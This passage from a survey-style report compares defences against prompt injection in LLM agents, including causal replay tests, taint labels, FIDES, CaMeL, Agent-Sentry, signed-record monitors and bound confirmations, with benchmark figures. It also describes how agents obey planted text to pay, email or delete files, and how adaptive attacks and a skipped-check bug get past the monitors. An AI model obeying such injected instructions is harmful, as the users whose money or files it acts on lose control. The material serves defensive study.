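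*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) groups near-identical passages before testing them. At each step, the agent also predicts one to three functions that it will probably need next. If it calls a different function, ActGuard measures which passages raise the probability of that call relative to the most likely predicted one. If it calls a predicted function, the arguments may still be false, so ActGuard searches earlier function results for text that resembles them. A verifier model examines these passages, ActGuard deletes those the verifier confirms as injections, and the agent chooses again. Unlike CausalArmor, ActGuard also checks the new call.

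With GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn, ActGuard reduced attack success from 51.1% to 2.1% without lowering the completion rate for harmless tasks. In one of the benchmark's three settings, removing the search for arguments raised attack success from 3.0% to 24.5%, more than removing any other component did. Many of the attacks in that setting evidently kept a plausible function and changed its arguments.

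### Replaying the step with weakened text

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the experiment by hiding the user's request and keeping the function results. The host program replaces the request with a neutral instruction that normally requires no function calls, then records any calls the model makes anyway. If the agent's real call closely resembles one of these, the program raises an alert, because the model made a similar call without the user's request.

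AttriGuard keeps the user's request and weakens the function results. He and colleagues start from a quantity that they call the control effect of the function results on a call $c$:

$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c).$$

Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent makes the call at step $t$, given the real history. The comparison, $p_t^{(0)}(c)$, uses an ideal history in which the function results still provide facts but no longer steer the agent. The formula has the same form as CausalArmor's, but the comparison keeps the invoice's account number instead of deleting the whole invoice. Since the ideal history doesn't exist and the probabilities are usually hidden, AttriGuard approximates the test:

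1. The agent proposes one or more calls from the real history.
2. A helper model rewrites the newest function results. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences, and it turns commands to the reader into reports of what the text says. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one action is necessary for another.
3. The host program builds a second history from the user's request, the agent's real earlier actions and the weakened results.
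4. The same agent model chooses its next action from the second history.
5. The program compares each proposed call with the calls from the replay. If the replay never uses the same function, the program blocks the call. If the function and arguments match, apart from formatting, it allows the call. If only the arguments differ, a judge model reads the user's task and both versions and decides.
6. For a blocked call, the program returns an empty result with a warning to continue the user's task, and the agent loop goes on.

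Reusing the agent's real actions in step 3 keeps the replay from diverging from the original run. An agent that started over might look up the calendar before the email, and such harmless differences would add up until the calls no longer matched. Step 5 needs a tolerant comparison because a model may word the same reply differently each time. When He and colleagues allowed only exact matches, completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.6% to 64.7% on GPT-4.1 mini.

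In Dana's summary conversation, the weakened email only reports that someone wants her correspondence sent elsewhere, so the replay should produce a summary and the program should block the real call. When she writes "Read this invoice and pay it", the rewritten invoice keeps the amount and account number, so the replay should make the same payment and the program should allow it.

An agent that always worked from the weakened text would not need the replay, but it would complete fewer harmless tasks. When He et al. tried this, completion of those tasks fell to 61.8%, because the rewriting also removes details the agent needs.

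### AttriGuard under attack

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four agent models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B) on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. They report that AttriGuard had a 0% attack success rate against four fixed attack templates, with about 3% less utility and about twice as many tokens. CaMeL, which plans without reading untrusted content, also reached 0%, but it lost about 20% of utility and used about five times as many tokens.

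The average loss was 3%, but Llama 3.3 70B lost about 20 points on AgentDojo's travel tasks. Those tasks can take up to 18 calls, and every legitimate call has to pass its own replay. Under attack, AttriGuard also raised the average time for an AgentDojo task on Gemini from 11 seconds to 32.

The weakening has to be fairly strong. When the helper model only turned structured data into sentences, attack success on GPT-4.1 mini rose to 12.2%.

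To test adaptive attacks, He and colleagues gave an automated attacker a description of each defence and feedback on what it had blocked. The attacker had up to 200 tries at each of 61 AgentDojo cases, and the Gemini tests also included a longer run of 500 tries. AttriGuard used its stricter rewriting against these attacks.

| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fixed attack | Up to 200 tries | Up to 500 tries |
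|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

The 6.6% is four cases out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 3% and 16%, but the gap to the other defences is still large. MELON probably performed so poorly because it relies on planted text working the same way whether or not the user's request is visible. An attacker can get around this by making the planted instruction depend on the request.

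The successful attacks on AttriGuard broke a different assumption. All of them aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. Reading another page can be a reasonable step in many tasks, so the attacker could drop every commanding phrase and present the site as a source of further information. The weakening step then had no commanding language to weaken, and the agent visited the site in the replay too. A mild hint would rarely have been enough to make the agent send a payment.

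### Blocked calls and final outcomes

AttriGuard did much worse on Ahad and colleagues' matched cases. In 240 trials of each kind, drawn from the 24 cases, it blocked 113 authorised calls (47.1%) and 87 unauthorised ones (36.3%). The 95% interval for the unauthorised rate minus the authorised rate runs from −36.3 to +14.6 percentage points. The data therefore don't show that AttriGuard blocks authorised calls more often, but they also give no sign that it can tell the two kinds apart overall.

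The comparison of calls explains how this happened.

| Stage | Authorised calls | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the replay exactly, so passed | 70 of 240 | 138 of 240 |
| Went to the judge model | 169 of 240 | 101 of 240 |
| Blocked by the judge model | 112 of 169 (66.3%) | 86 of 101 (85.1%) |

The judge was stricter with unauthorised calls, but fewer of them reached it. In more than half of the trials, the replay made exactly the same unauthorised call, so the program allowed it without sending it to the judge. Ahad and colleagues could not establish why the replay made those calls.

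They also ran AttriGuard with a working agent on 14 ordinary tasks. The outside text was clean, agreed with the user or conflicted with the user. They ran each task with each kind of text five times with the defence on and five times with it off, for 420 runs in all. When the text conflicted with the user, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The interval for this reduction was 4.3 to 42.9 percentage points.

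The results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. In the matched cases, the experimenters chose the call, whether or not an agent would have made it. In the live runs, as in He and colleagues' benchmarks, the agent chose the call, so an agent that never proposed the unauthorised one couldn't fail the test. Even with no defence, the agent in the live runs reached the unauthorised outcome in only 24% of the conflict runs.

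That can't be the whole explanation. If AttriGuard had stopped only 36.3% of the unauthorised calls in the live runs, about 11 of the 17 bad outcomes should have remained, but only two did. The calls that agents made under the influence of planted text were evidently easier to catch than those in the matched cases. This fits AttriGuard's design, which looks for calls that depend on the text steering the agent, as many of the supplied calls did not. The matched cases were also deliberately difficult, because both calls used the same function and a value often came from a function result, whereas many benchmark attacks demand something unrelated to the user's task.

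In the conflict runs, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorised calls, and in all nine runs the user did not get the intended result. Overall, the user got the intended result in 38 of 70 conflict runs without AttriGuard and 47 of 70 with it, a gain that could be due to chance. With AttriGuard, the count fell from 41 to 35 when the text was clean and from 60 to 52 when the text agreed with the user.

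The two remaining failures may not have come from the causal test. In the version that Ahad and colleagues examined, blocking a call could cause the program to skip the check on the next batch of calls. Of 168 privileged calls in the defended runs, 18 executed unchecked, and two of those produced the unauthorised outcome. No other defended run is known to have ended that way. A small patch restored the check. Anyone who builds a similar defence should test the calls that follow a block as carefully as the first one.

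### Where the user has delegated the decision

AttriGuard does not cover total delegation, as with the to-do list that an attacker can edit. He et al. removed 4 of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks and 62 of its 944 attack cases, either because they involved total delegation or because the attack involved no function call. The 0% applies only to the remaining tasks and cases.

AttriGuard's scope includes partial delegation, but the boundary isn't sharp. The more decisions a user leaves to the content, the less influence the content needs to cause a call, and the less there is for a causal test to detect. In the website attacks, for example, the users had not asked for that site, but their tasks left room for it.

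If a criminal changed the account number on Dana's invoice without adding any instructions, CausalArmor would probably flag the email, just as it would flag the genuine invoice, and the cleaning model would find no instruction to remove. In AttriGuard's replay, the agent would read the same false number and make the same payment. The limit that Fei and colleagues proved applies to these tests too. They can correctly link the payment to Dana's request and the account number to the invoice without revealing that the number is false.

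He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm flagged calls instead of blocking them, which might have saved some of the nine lost results in the live runs. Confirmation wouldn't help with the false account number, because nothing would cause AttriGuard to flag the payment. A developer who wants Dana to check that payment has to ask her about every payment to an account she hasn't used before, whatever the result of the causal test.

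## Tracking origin and permission outside the text

When Dana's assistant opens the supplier's email, the host program can identify the text as coming from outside the shop. Most of the checks described so far lose that information once the email joins the history, then try to recover it from words, markers or the model's behaviour. The host program could instead record where each value came from and check that record before any function runs. Nothing an attacker writes in the email changes the record.

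### Taint labels

Such a record is called a taint label. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics for conventional software in 1976, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents. The simplest version has two labels, trusted ($T$) and untrusted ($U$). The host program labels each value when it arrives. A value made from other values takes the least trusted label among them:

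$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n, \qquad T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U.$$

Before each call, the program checks the labels against a rule for that function, which can treat the parts of the call separately. For `send_email`, the rule might require a trusted recipient and a trusted decision to send, but accept an untrusted message body, because Dana often wants to forward what somebody else wrote.

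Labels can also list who may read a value, and a value made from two others keeps only the readers they share. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose assistant answers his email. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Alex is the only permitted reader of a reply based on both emails, so the program stops the assistant from sending it to Marco by mistake, although nobody has attacked the assistant.

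The next table follows the trust labels through "Read this invoice and pay it".

| Step | What happens | Label of the model's context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana's request arrives | Trusted |
| 2 | The model calls `read_email`, which the rules always allow | Trusted |
| 3 | The host program adds the invoice to the history | Untrusted |
| 4 | The model proposes `make_payment` | Untrusted, so the program blocks the call |

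At step 3, the whole conversation becomes tainted. The program can't determine which words the model used, so it must treat everything the model writes afterwards as influenced by the invoice. If Dana next asks for an email to Priya and types the address herself, the program blocks that as well. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, this simple scheme cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack.

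Labels handle the transfer to Alice well. If the developer trusts the bank's own records, the account number the agent looks up stays trusted and the payment goes through, whereas the causal tests in the last section often flagged such lookups.

### Hiding the email from the model that plans

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, slows the spread by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls. The host program stores the text in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the history. The model can use the name as an argument, and the program replaces it with the text just before the call. When the text has to be read, a second model that can't call functions reads it and puts its answer in another untrusted variable. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern.

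Dana's payment now takes three calls. The model fetches the email into a variable, has the second model extract the amount and account number, and calls `make_payment` with the names of the results. The model had read only Dana's words when it decided to pay, so that decision is trusted, but the account number is still untrusted because it came from the email.

The developer has to choose between two rules for this case. A rule that requires a trusted account number blocks the payment or turns it into a question for Dana. A rule that accepts an untrusted one lets her payment through, but also lets it through when a criminal has altered the invoice. Costa and colleagues took the second option, leaving arguments unchecked in their benchmark rules. Labels do record the route by which the number arrived, which a check on text alone lacks, but if the criminal is writing from the supplier's own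 mailbox, that route is the usual one too.

Some requests require a plan that depends on the content, such as "if there's a meeting request in my email, put it in the calendar". FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. A rule may then accept the answer, because one untrusted bit gives an attacker very little control. An attacker can cause a wrong yes but can't insert an instruction to email a third person. This seems to be the best available way to handle partial delegation, though Costa and colleagues left it out of their AgentDojo runs because few tasks there needed it.

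The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The percentages are legitimate tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Design | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and rules, model reads everything | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
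| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zero counts of successful attacks are due in large part to the set-up. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field that they had wrongly trusted. A developer does not know in advance which fields attacks will use. Costa and colleagues also corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand, judging that none of the three successes it had counted against FIDES with rules was a real injection.

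FIDES with rules completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than labels alone, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. On GPT-4o, it still completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Many of the banking failures were by design, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The design also uses more time and tokens, since every question to the second model is an extra call.

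Hiding text can lead the model to act on incomplete information. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The model could see amounts and dates but not the hidden subject lines, so it judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The change broke no rule, and the benchmark scored it as a success.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

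CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is stricter. One model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything untrusted, so an injected instruction can't add a step. A second model handles the untrusted text, and the values carry labels that the host program checks at each call.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on anything the agent finds along the way. CaMeL should manage "Pay this invoice", where the steps are obvious in advance, but it can't manage "Sort out whatever the supplier needs". FIDES lets the planning model open a variable, though this makes its context untrusted.

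The loss of utility depends on the tasks. *Agent-Sentry* reports a far worse result than the 20% loss that He and colleagues measured. On a mixture of AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of legitimate tasks, at 26.6 seconds each. Agent-Sentry is a rival design, so its figures for CaMeL deserve some suspicion. But one would expect a larger loss on this mixture, since AgentDyn's tasks are open-ended, and *Agent-Sentry* cites a utility of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn alone. AgentDyn is meant to test whether defences leave agents usable. It is a poor guide to security because its attacks are fairly weak against the newest models, as *AgentDyn* (2026) acknowledges.

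Designers of such systems openly accept this loss. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper whose patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

Fixed rules are meant to hold up against an attacker who adapts, which most filters did not, but there is little direct evidence yet that they do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one defence outside the model by reproducing an experiment on Progent, the system that turns a request into a list of permitted calls. Attack success was 4.2% before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. The sample was tiny (n = 3), and the paper leaves the same test of CaMeL to future work.

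### Learning what normal use looks like

People have to write the rules for FIDES and CaMeL, but Agent-Sentry tries to learn its rules from an agent's past runs. For every call, it records whether each argument came from the user's request, a trusted function or an untrusted one, and these records form a graph of the run. A classifier scores the proposed call on 17 features of the graph, such as the order of earlier calls and whether an account number appears word for word in an untrusted email. Agent-Sentry allows calls that score below 0.33 and blocks those that score 0.66 or above.

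The system checks calls in between against a list of recipients, accounts and similar values from past legitimate runs. If every value in the call is on the list and came from a trusted source, the call passes. Otherwise, a language model decides whether to allow it, using the user's request and short excerpts of the untrusted text.

The source of a value matters as much as the value itself. In one test task, the user wants to write to a colleague, so her address is a proper recipient. In another, the user wants to delete a calendar event, and an injected instruction directs the agent to email the same address. A list of permitted recipients must get one of these cases wrong, because it either includes the address or doesn't. Agent-Sentry marks the injected email as ambiguous because the address came from an untrusted source, and the judge blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

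Dana's payment would probably take the same path. *Agent-Sentry* uses almost the same example, in which a user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file that contains a new account number. The judge checks the passage that supplied the number, allowing the call if the passage reads like an ordinary bill and blocking it if the passage reads like a command. The paper acknowledges that a forged invoice that looks real gets through.

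Its results vary a great deal with what the system had already seen.

| Test | Design of the first layer | Legitimate runs allowed | Successful injections blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own benchmark, on runs held back from training | Learned classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, held-back runs | Learned classifier | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, held-back runs | Rules built from hand-made detectors | 87.1% | 93.2% |
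| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, after training only on its own benchmark | Learned classifier | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, same runs for fitting and testing | Rules built from hand-made detectors | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's headline figures are in the last row. The argument for using them is that the people who write Progent's and CaMeL's rules also know the whole environment in advance. But Dana's next request won't be among the recorded runs, so the held-back rows are a better forecast. They may underestimate performance at a large company, because the two public benchmarks supplied only 126 legitimate runs to learn from. All the figures come from replaying recorded runs, so an agent had no chance to recover from a block.

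A run with the checks took 4.3 seconds on average, about a sixth of CaMeL's time. On its own benchmark, the version with the learned classifier used the language model for only 3.1% of decisions.

Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model to report where each argument came from, so an injection that steers the model may steer the report too. It cross-checks the reports, for instance by searching untrusted text for a value that the model attributes to the user, but this only reduces the problem. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes how a system produces a record from how it protects the record from later changes. A signature protects against later changes, but it doesn't correct a report that was wrong when the model produced it.

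### Labels that somebody else declares

A host program can label an email because it fetched the email, but it has much less information about a function that belongs to another company. WebMCP, a browser interface that Google is testing in Chrome, lets a website offer functions to an agent. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that sites set `untrustedContentHint` on functions that return text from their users or from elsewhere, and `readOnlyHint` on functions that change nothing. For example, a shop's function for reading product reviews would have both hints.

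These hints are declarations by the site, and the agent decides how to use them. The first is a reason to treat the result with more care, and the second helps the agent decide when to ask the user for confirmation. An honest site's hint is valuable because the site knows which of its text came from strangers. A dishonest site can leave out the first hint, or put the second on a function that places an order. An agent can therefore safely become more cautious because of a hint, but it shouldn't become less cautious. It should also treat a missing hint as no information, which OpenClaw got wrong when it read a missing `trusted: false` flag as a sign of trust.

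Microsoft suggests a similar use of the hints in the Model Context Protocol, a standard many agents use to connect to outside functions. An agent could treat all results from functions that reach the open internet as untrusted, and all results from functions that need a login as private. This is crude, but it avoids having to write a labelling rule for each function.

### Signed records and scoped permissions

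Labels describe where data came from. A separate piece of code, which security engineers call a reference monitor, has to intercept every call and act on the labels. It sits between the model and the functions and does not rely on the model's description of anything.

Leong built a monitor for an agent that manages files and keeps a memory. The first of its two parts checks what enters the model's context. Each legitimate memory record carries an HMAC, a code computed from the record's content and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can compute a matching code for a changed record. The monitor also rejects records that are more than 300 seconds old or that it has seen before.

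The second part checks the model's outgoing function calls. Before the model runs, the host program may issue a permission, which the model never sees, for one kind of action in one folder. When the model proposes a deletion, the monitor reads the path from the call's arguments and checks whether it is inside the permitted folder.

Leong ran 1,350 trials in a sandbox with real files, using GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

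| What the trial contained | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record | 750 | The monitor rejected all 750 |
| A validly signed record asking for a deletion, with no permission issued | 150 | Models tried 123 times; the monitor denied every attempt |
| A validly signed record asking for a deletion outside the permitted folder | 108 | Models tried 86 times; the monitor denied every attempt |
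| A validly signed record asking for a deletion inside the permitted folder | 42 | Files deleted in 31 |
| A deletion that the owner had approved | 150 | Files deleted in 120 |
| A harmless request to list or archive files | 150 | Models made a call in 146 |

No file outside a permission's scope was deleted in any trial. In the 42 trials in the fourth row, a legitimate program had signed a record whose words an attacker chose. The signature was genuine and the folder was permitted, so the monitor followed its rules and allowed the files to be deleted. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

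Suppose Dana's host program gives the assistant permission to pay listed suppliers up to £700. This stops payments to a criminal's new account number. But if a listed supplier hides a request for a second payment in an email and the model obeys, the payment goes through. Dana could narrow the permission to one payment for one invoice, but then someone has to issue a permission for every invoice.

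The zeros in Leong's results differ from a low attack success rate. A record with the wrong code always fails the test because the test is arithmetic. The 750 trials ended before any model ran, so they confirm that the program computes the code properly but don't measure how hard the system is to defeat. The attempts to delete files outside the folder came from a small set of texts, and no attacker revised them after a failure. Someone trying to beat the monitor would try to steal the key or obtain a permission. They might also exploit the moment between the check and the deletion, or find text that the monitor and the file system interpret differently. Leong tested none of these attacks and lists them as open.

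Correctness tests are still worth running, because they find mistakes in code that looks plainly right. An earlier version of the monitor compared paths as text. In 34 of the 86 attempts outside the folder, the path led through a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points somewhere else, and the text comparison would have allowed all 34. A separate set of tests found that a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the freshness check because its calculated age was negative.

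Leong also reports gaps in coverage. Gemini made three calls to a code-execution tool that the monitor did not cover. The sandbox had no such tool, so nothing ran, but a real agent might have one. The function for listing files never checked its path. In another experiment, with fixed source labels, full enforcement cut attack success from 18.5% to 0% but also blocked every legitimate privileged request that came from a user or a function.

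The 120 successes with approved deletions understate what the monitor allows. Most of the failures were Claude's, because the test cut off its output at 500 tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, successes rose to 144 of 150, but deletions induced by an attacker inside the folder also rose, from 31 to 36 of 42.

### Tying a confirmation to one operation

When neither a label nor a permission settles the matter, the host program can ask Dana. What she approves should be the exact operation that then runs, which takes a few steps:

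1. The program fixes the proposed call, with every variable replaced by its real value.
2. It shows Dana the function, the recipient, the amount and the account number in a window that the model can't write to.
3. When she clicks, it stores a fingerprint of that call, computed from the function name and all the arguments, which is valid once and for a short time.
4. Just before execution, it computes the fingerprint again and runs the call only if the two match.

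If an injection changes the account number after her click, the fingerprints differ and nothing happens. Google's Agent Development Kit failed at the fourth step because the program never compared the arguments with the original call. Gemini's check on delayed calls failed at the second step because the assistant did something other than what the user thought they were agreeing to. Single-use permissions are simple to build. When Leong presented 452 used permissions a second time, the monitor rejected all of them, although the test ran in a single process.

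None of this helps if Dana can't tell a good account number from a bad one. The window could use the labels to show her that the number came from an email and that her last payment to this supplier went to a different account. Microsoft wants its dialogs to show where untrusted data came from. Kolluri and colleagues also expect labels to help, but they leave the design of such a window to future work and warn that attackers will try to manipulate what it shows.

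Approvals also take up the user's attention. Kolluri and colleagues measure this by counting the approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes. The table shows results for o3-mini on AgentDojo.

| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Approve only calls that break a label rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
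| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

This makes labels look more beneficial than the utility figures did. An agent without labels may complete more tasks, but only because somebody approves its calls or nobody checks them.

Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, gives the planning model the labels and rules so that it can avoid breaking the rules. It can also ask the user to endorse data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, Dana can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. With a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals where FIDES needed 36.8, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

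Endorsement is not limited to one operation. When Dana endorses a text, anything it later leads the model to do counts as trusted. If the email also contains an instruction in white letters on a white background, she has endorsed that too. A program that offers endorsement should at least show her the plain characters that the model will read. For a payment, approving the call itself looks safer, even though it takes more clicks.

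The counts also depend on people approving the right calls and rejecting the injected ones, but most testers in Anthropic's study let the dangerous command through. Labels help mainly by reducing the number of approval requests, which makes people more likely to read each one properly.

### Products that track labels

In products, label tracking is recent and mostly experimental. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, but developers have to switch it on. In its worked example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, and a hostile report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the contents are labeled "private" and the comment function accepts only public data, so the program blocks the post or asks a person.

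GitHub's coding agent Copilot CLI has experimental support behind a setting called `FIDES_IFC`, which applies rules only to selected GitHub functions. GitHub's own server labels text from public repositories as untrusted and text from private ones as trusted. This is a sensible default, but if a colleague pastes a customer's email into a private repository, the email is labeled as trusted. Microsoft says GitHub's agentic workflows enforce similar rules.

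Asking for confirmation is much more common than using labels. For example, Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only functions automatically and asks before running others. OpenClaw's provenance field is a kind of label, but it covers whole messages, not the values inside them.

Microsoft acknowledges three limits of its release. Once an untrusted report enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the report. The approval prompt covers the blocked call but doesn't show the user all the labels behind it. And a function the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse that default. It should for an agent that reads strangers' email, because a forgotten label would then cause an unnecessary approval prompt instead of an unchecked payment.
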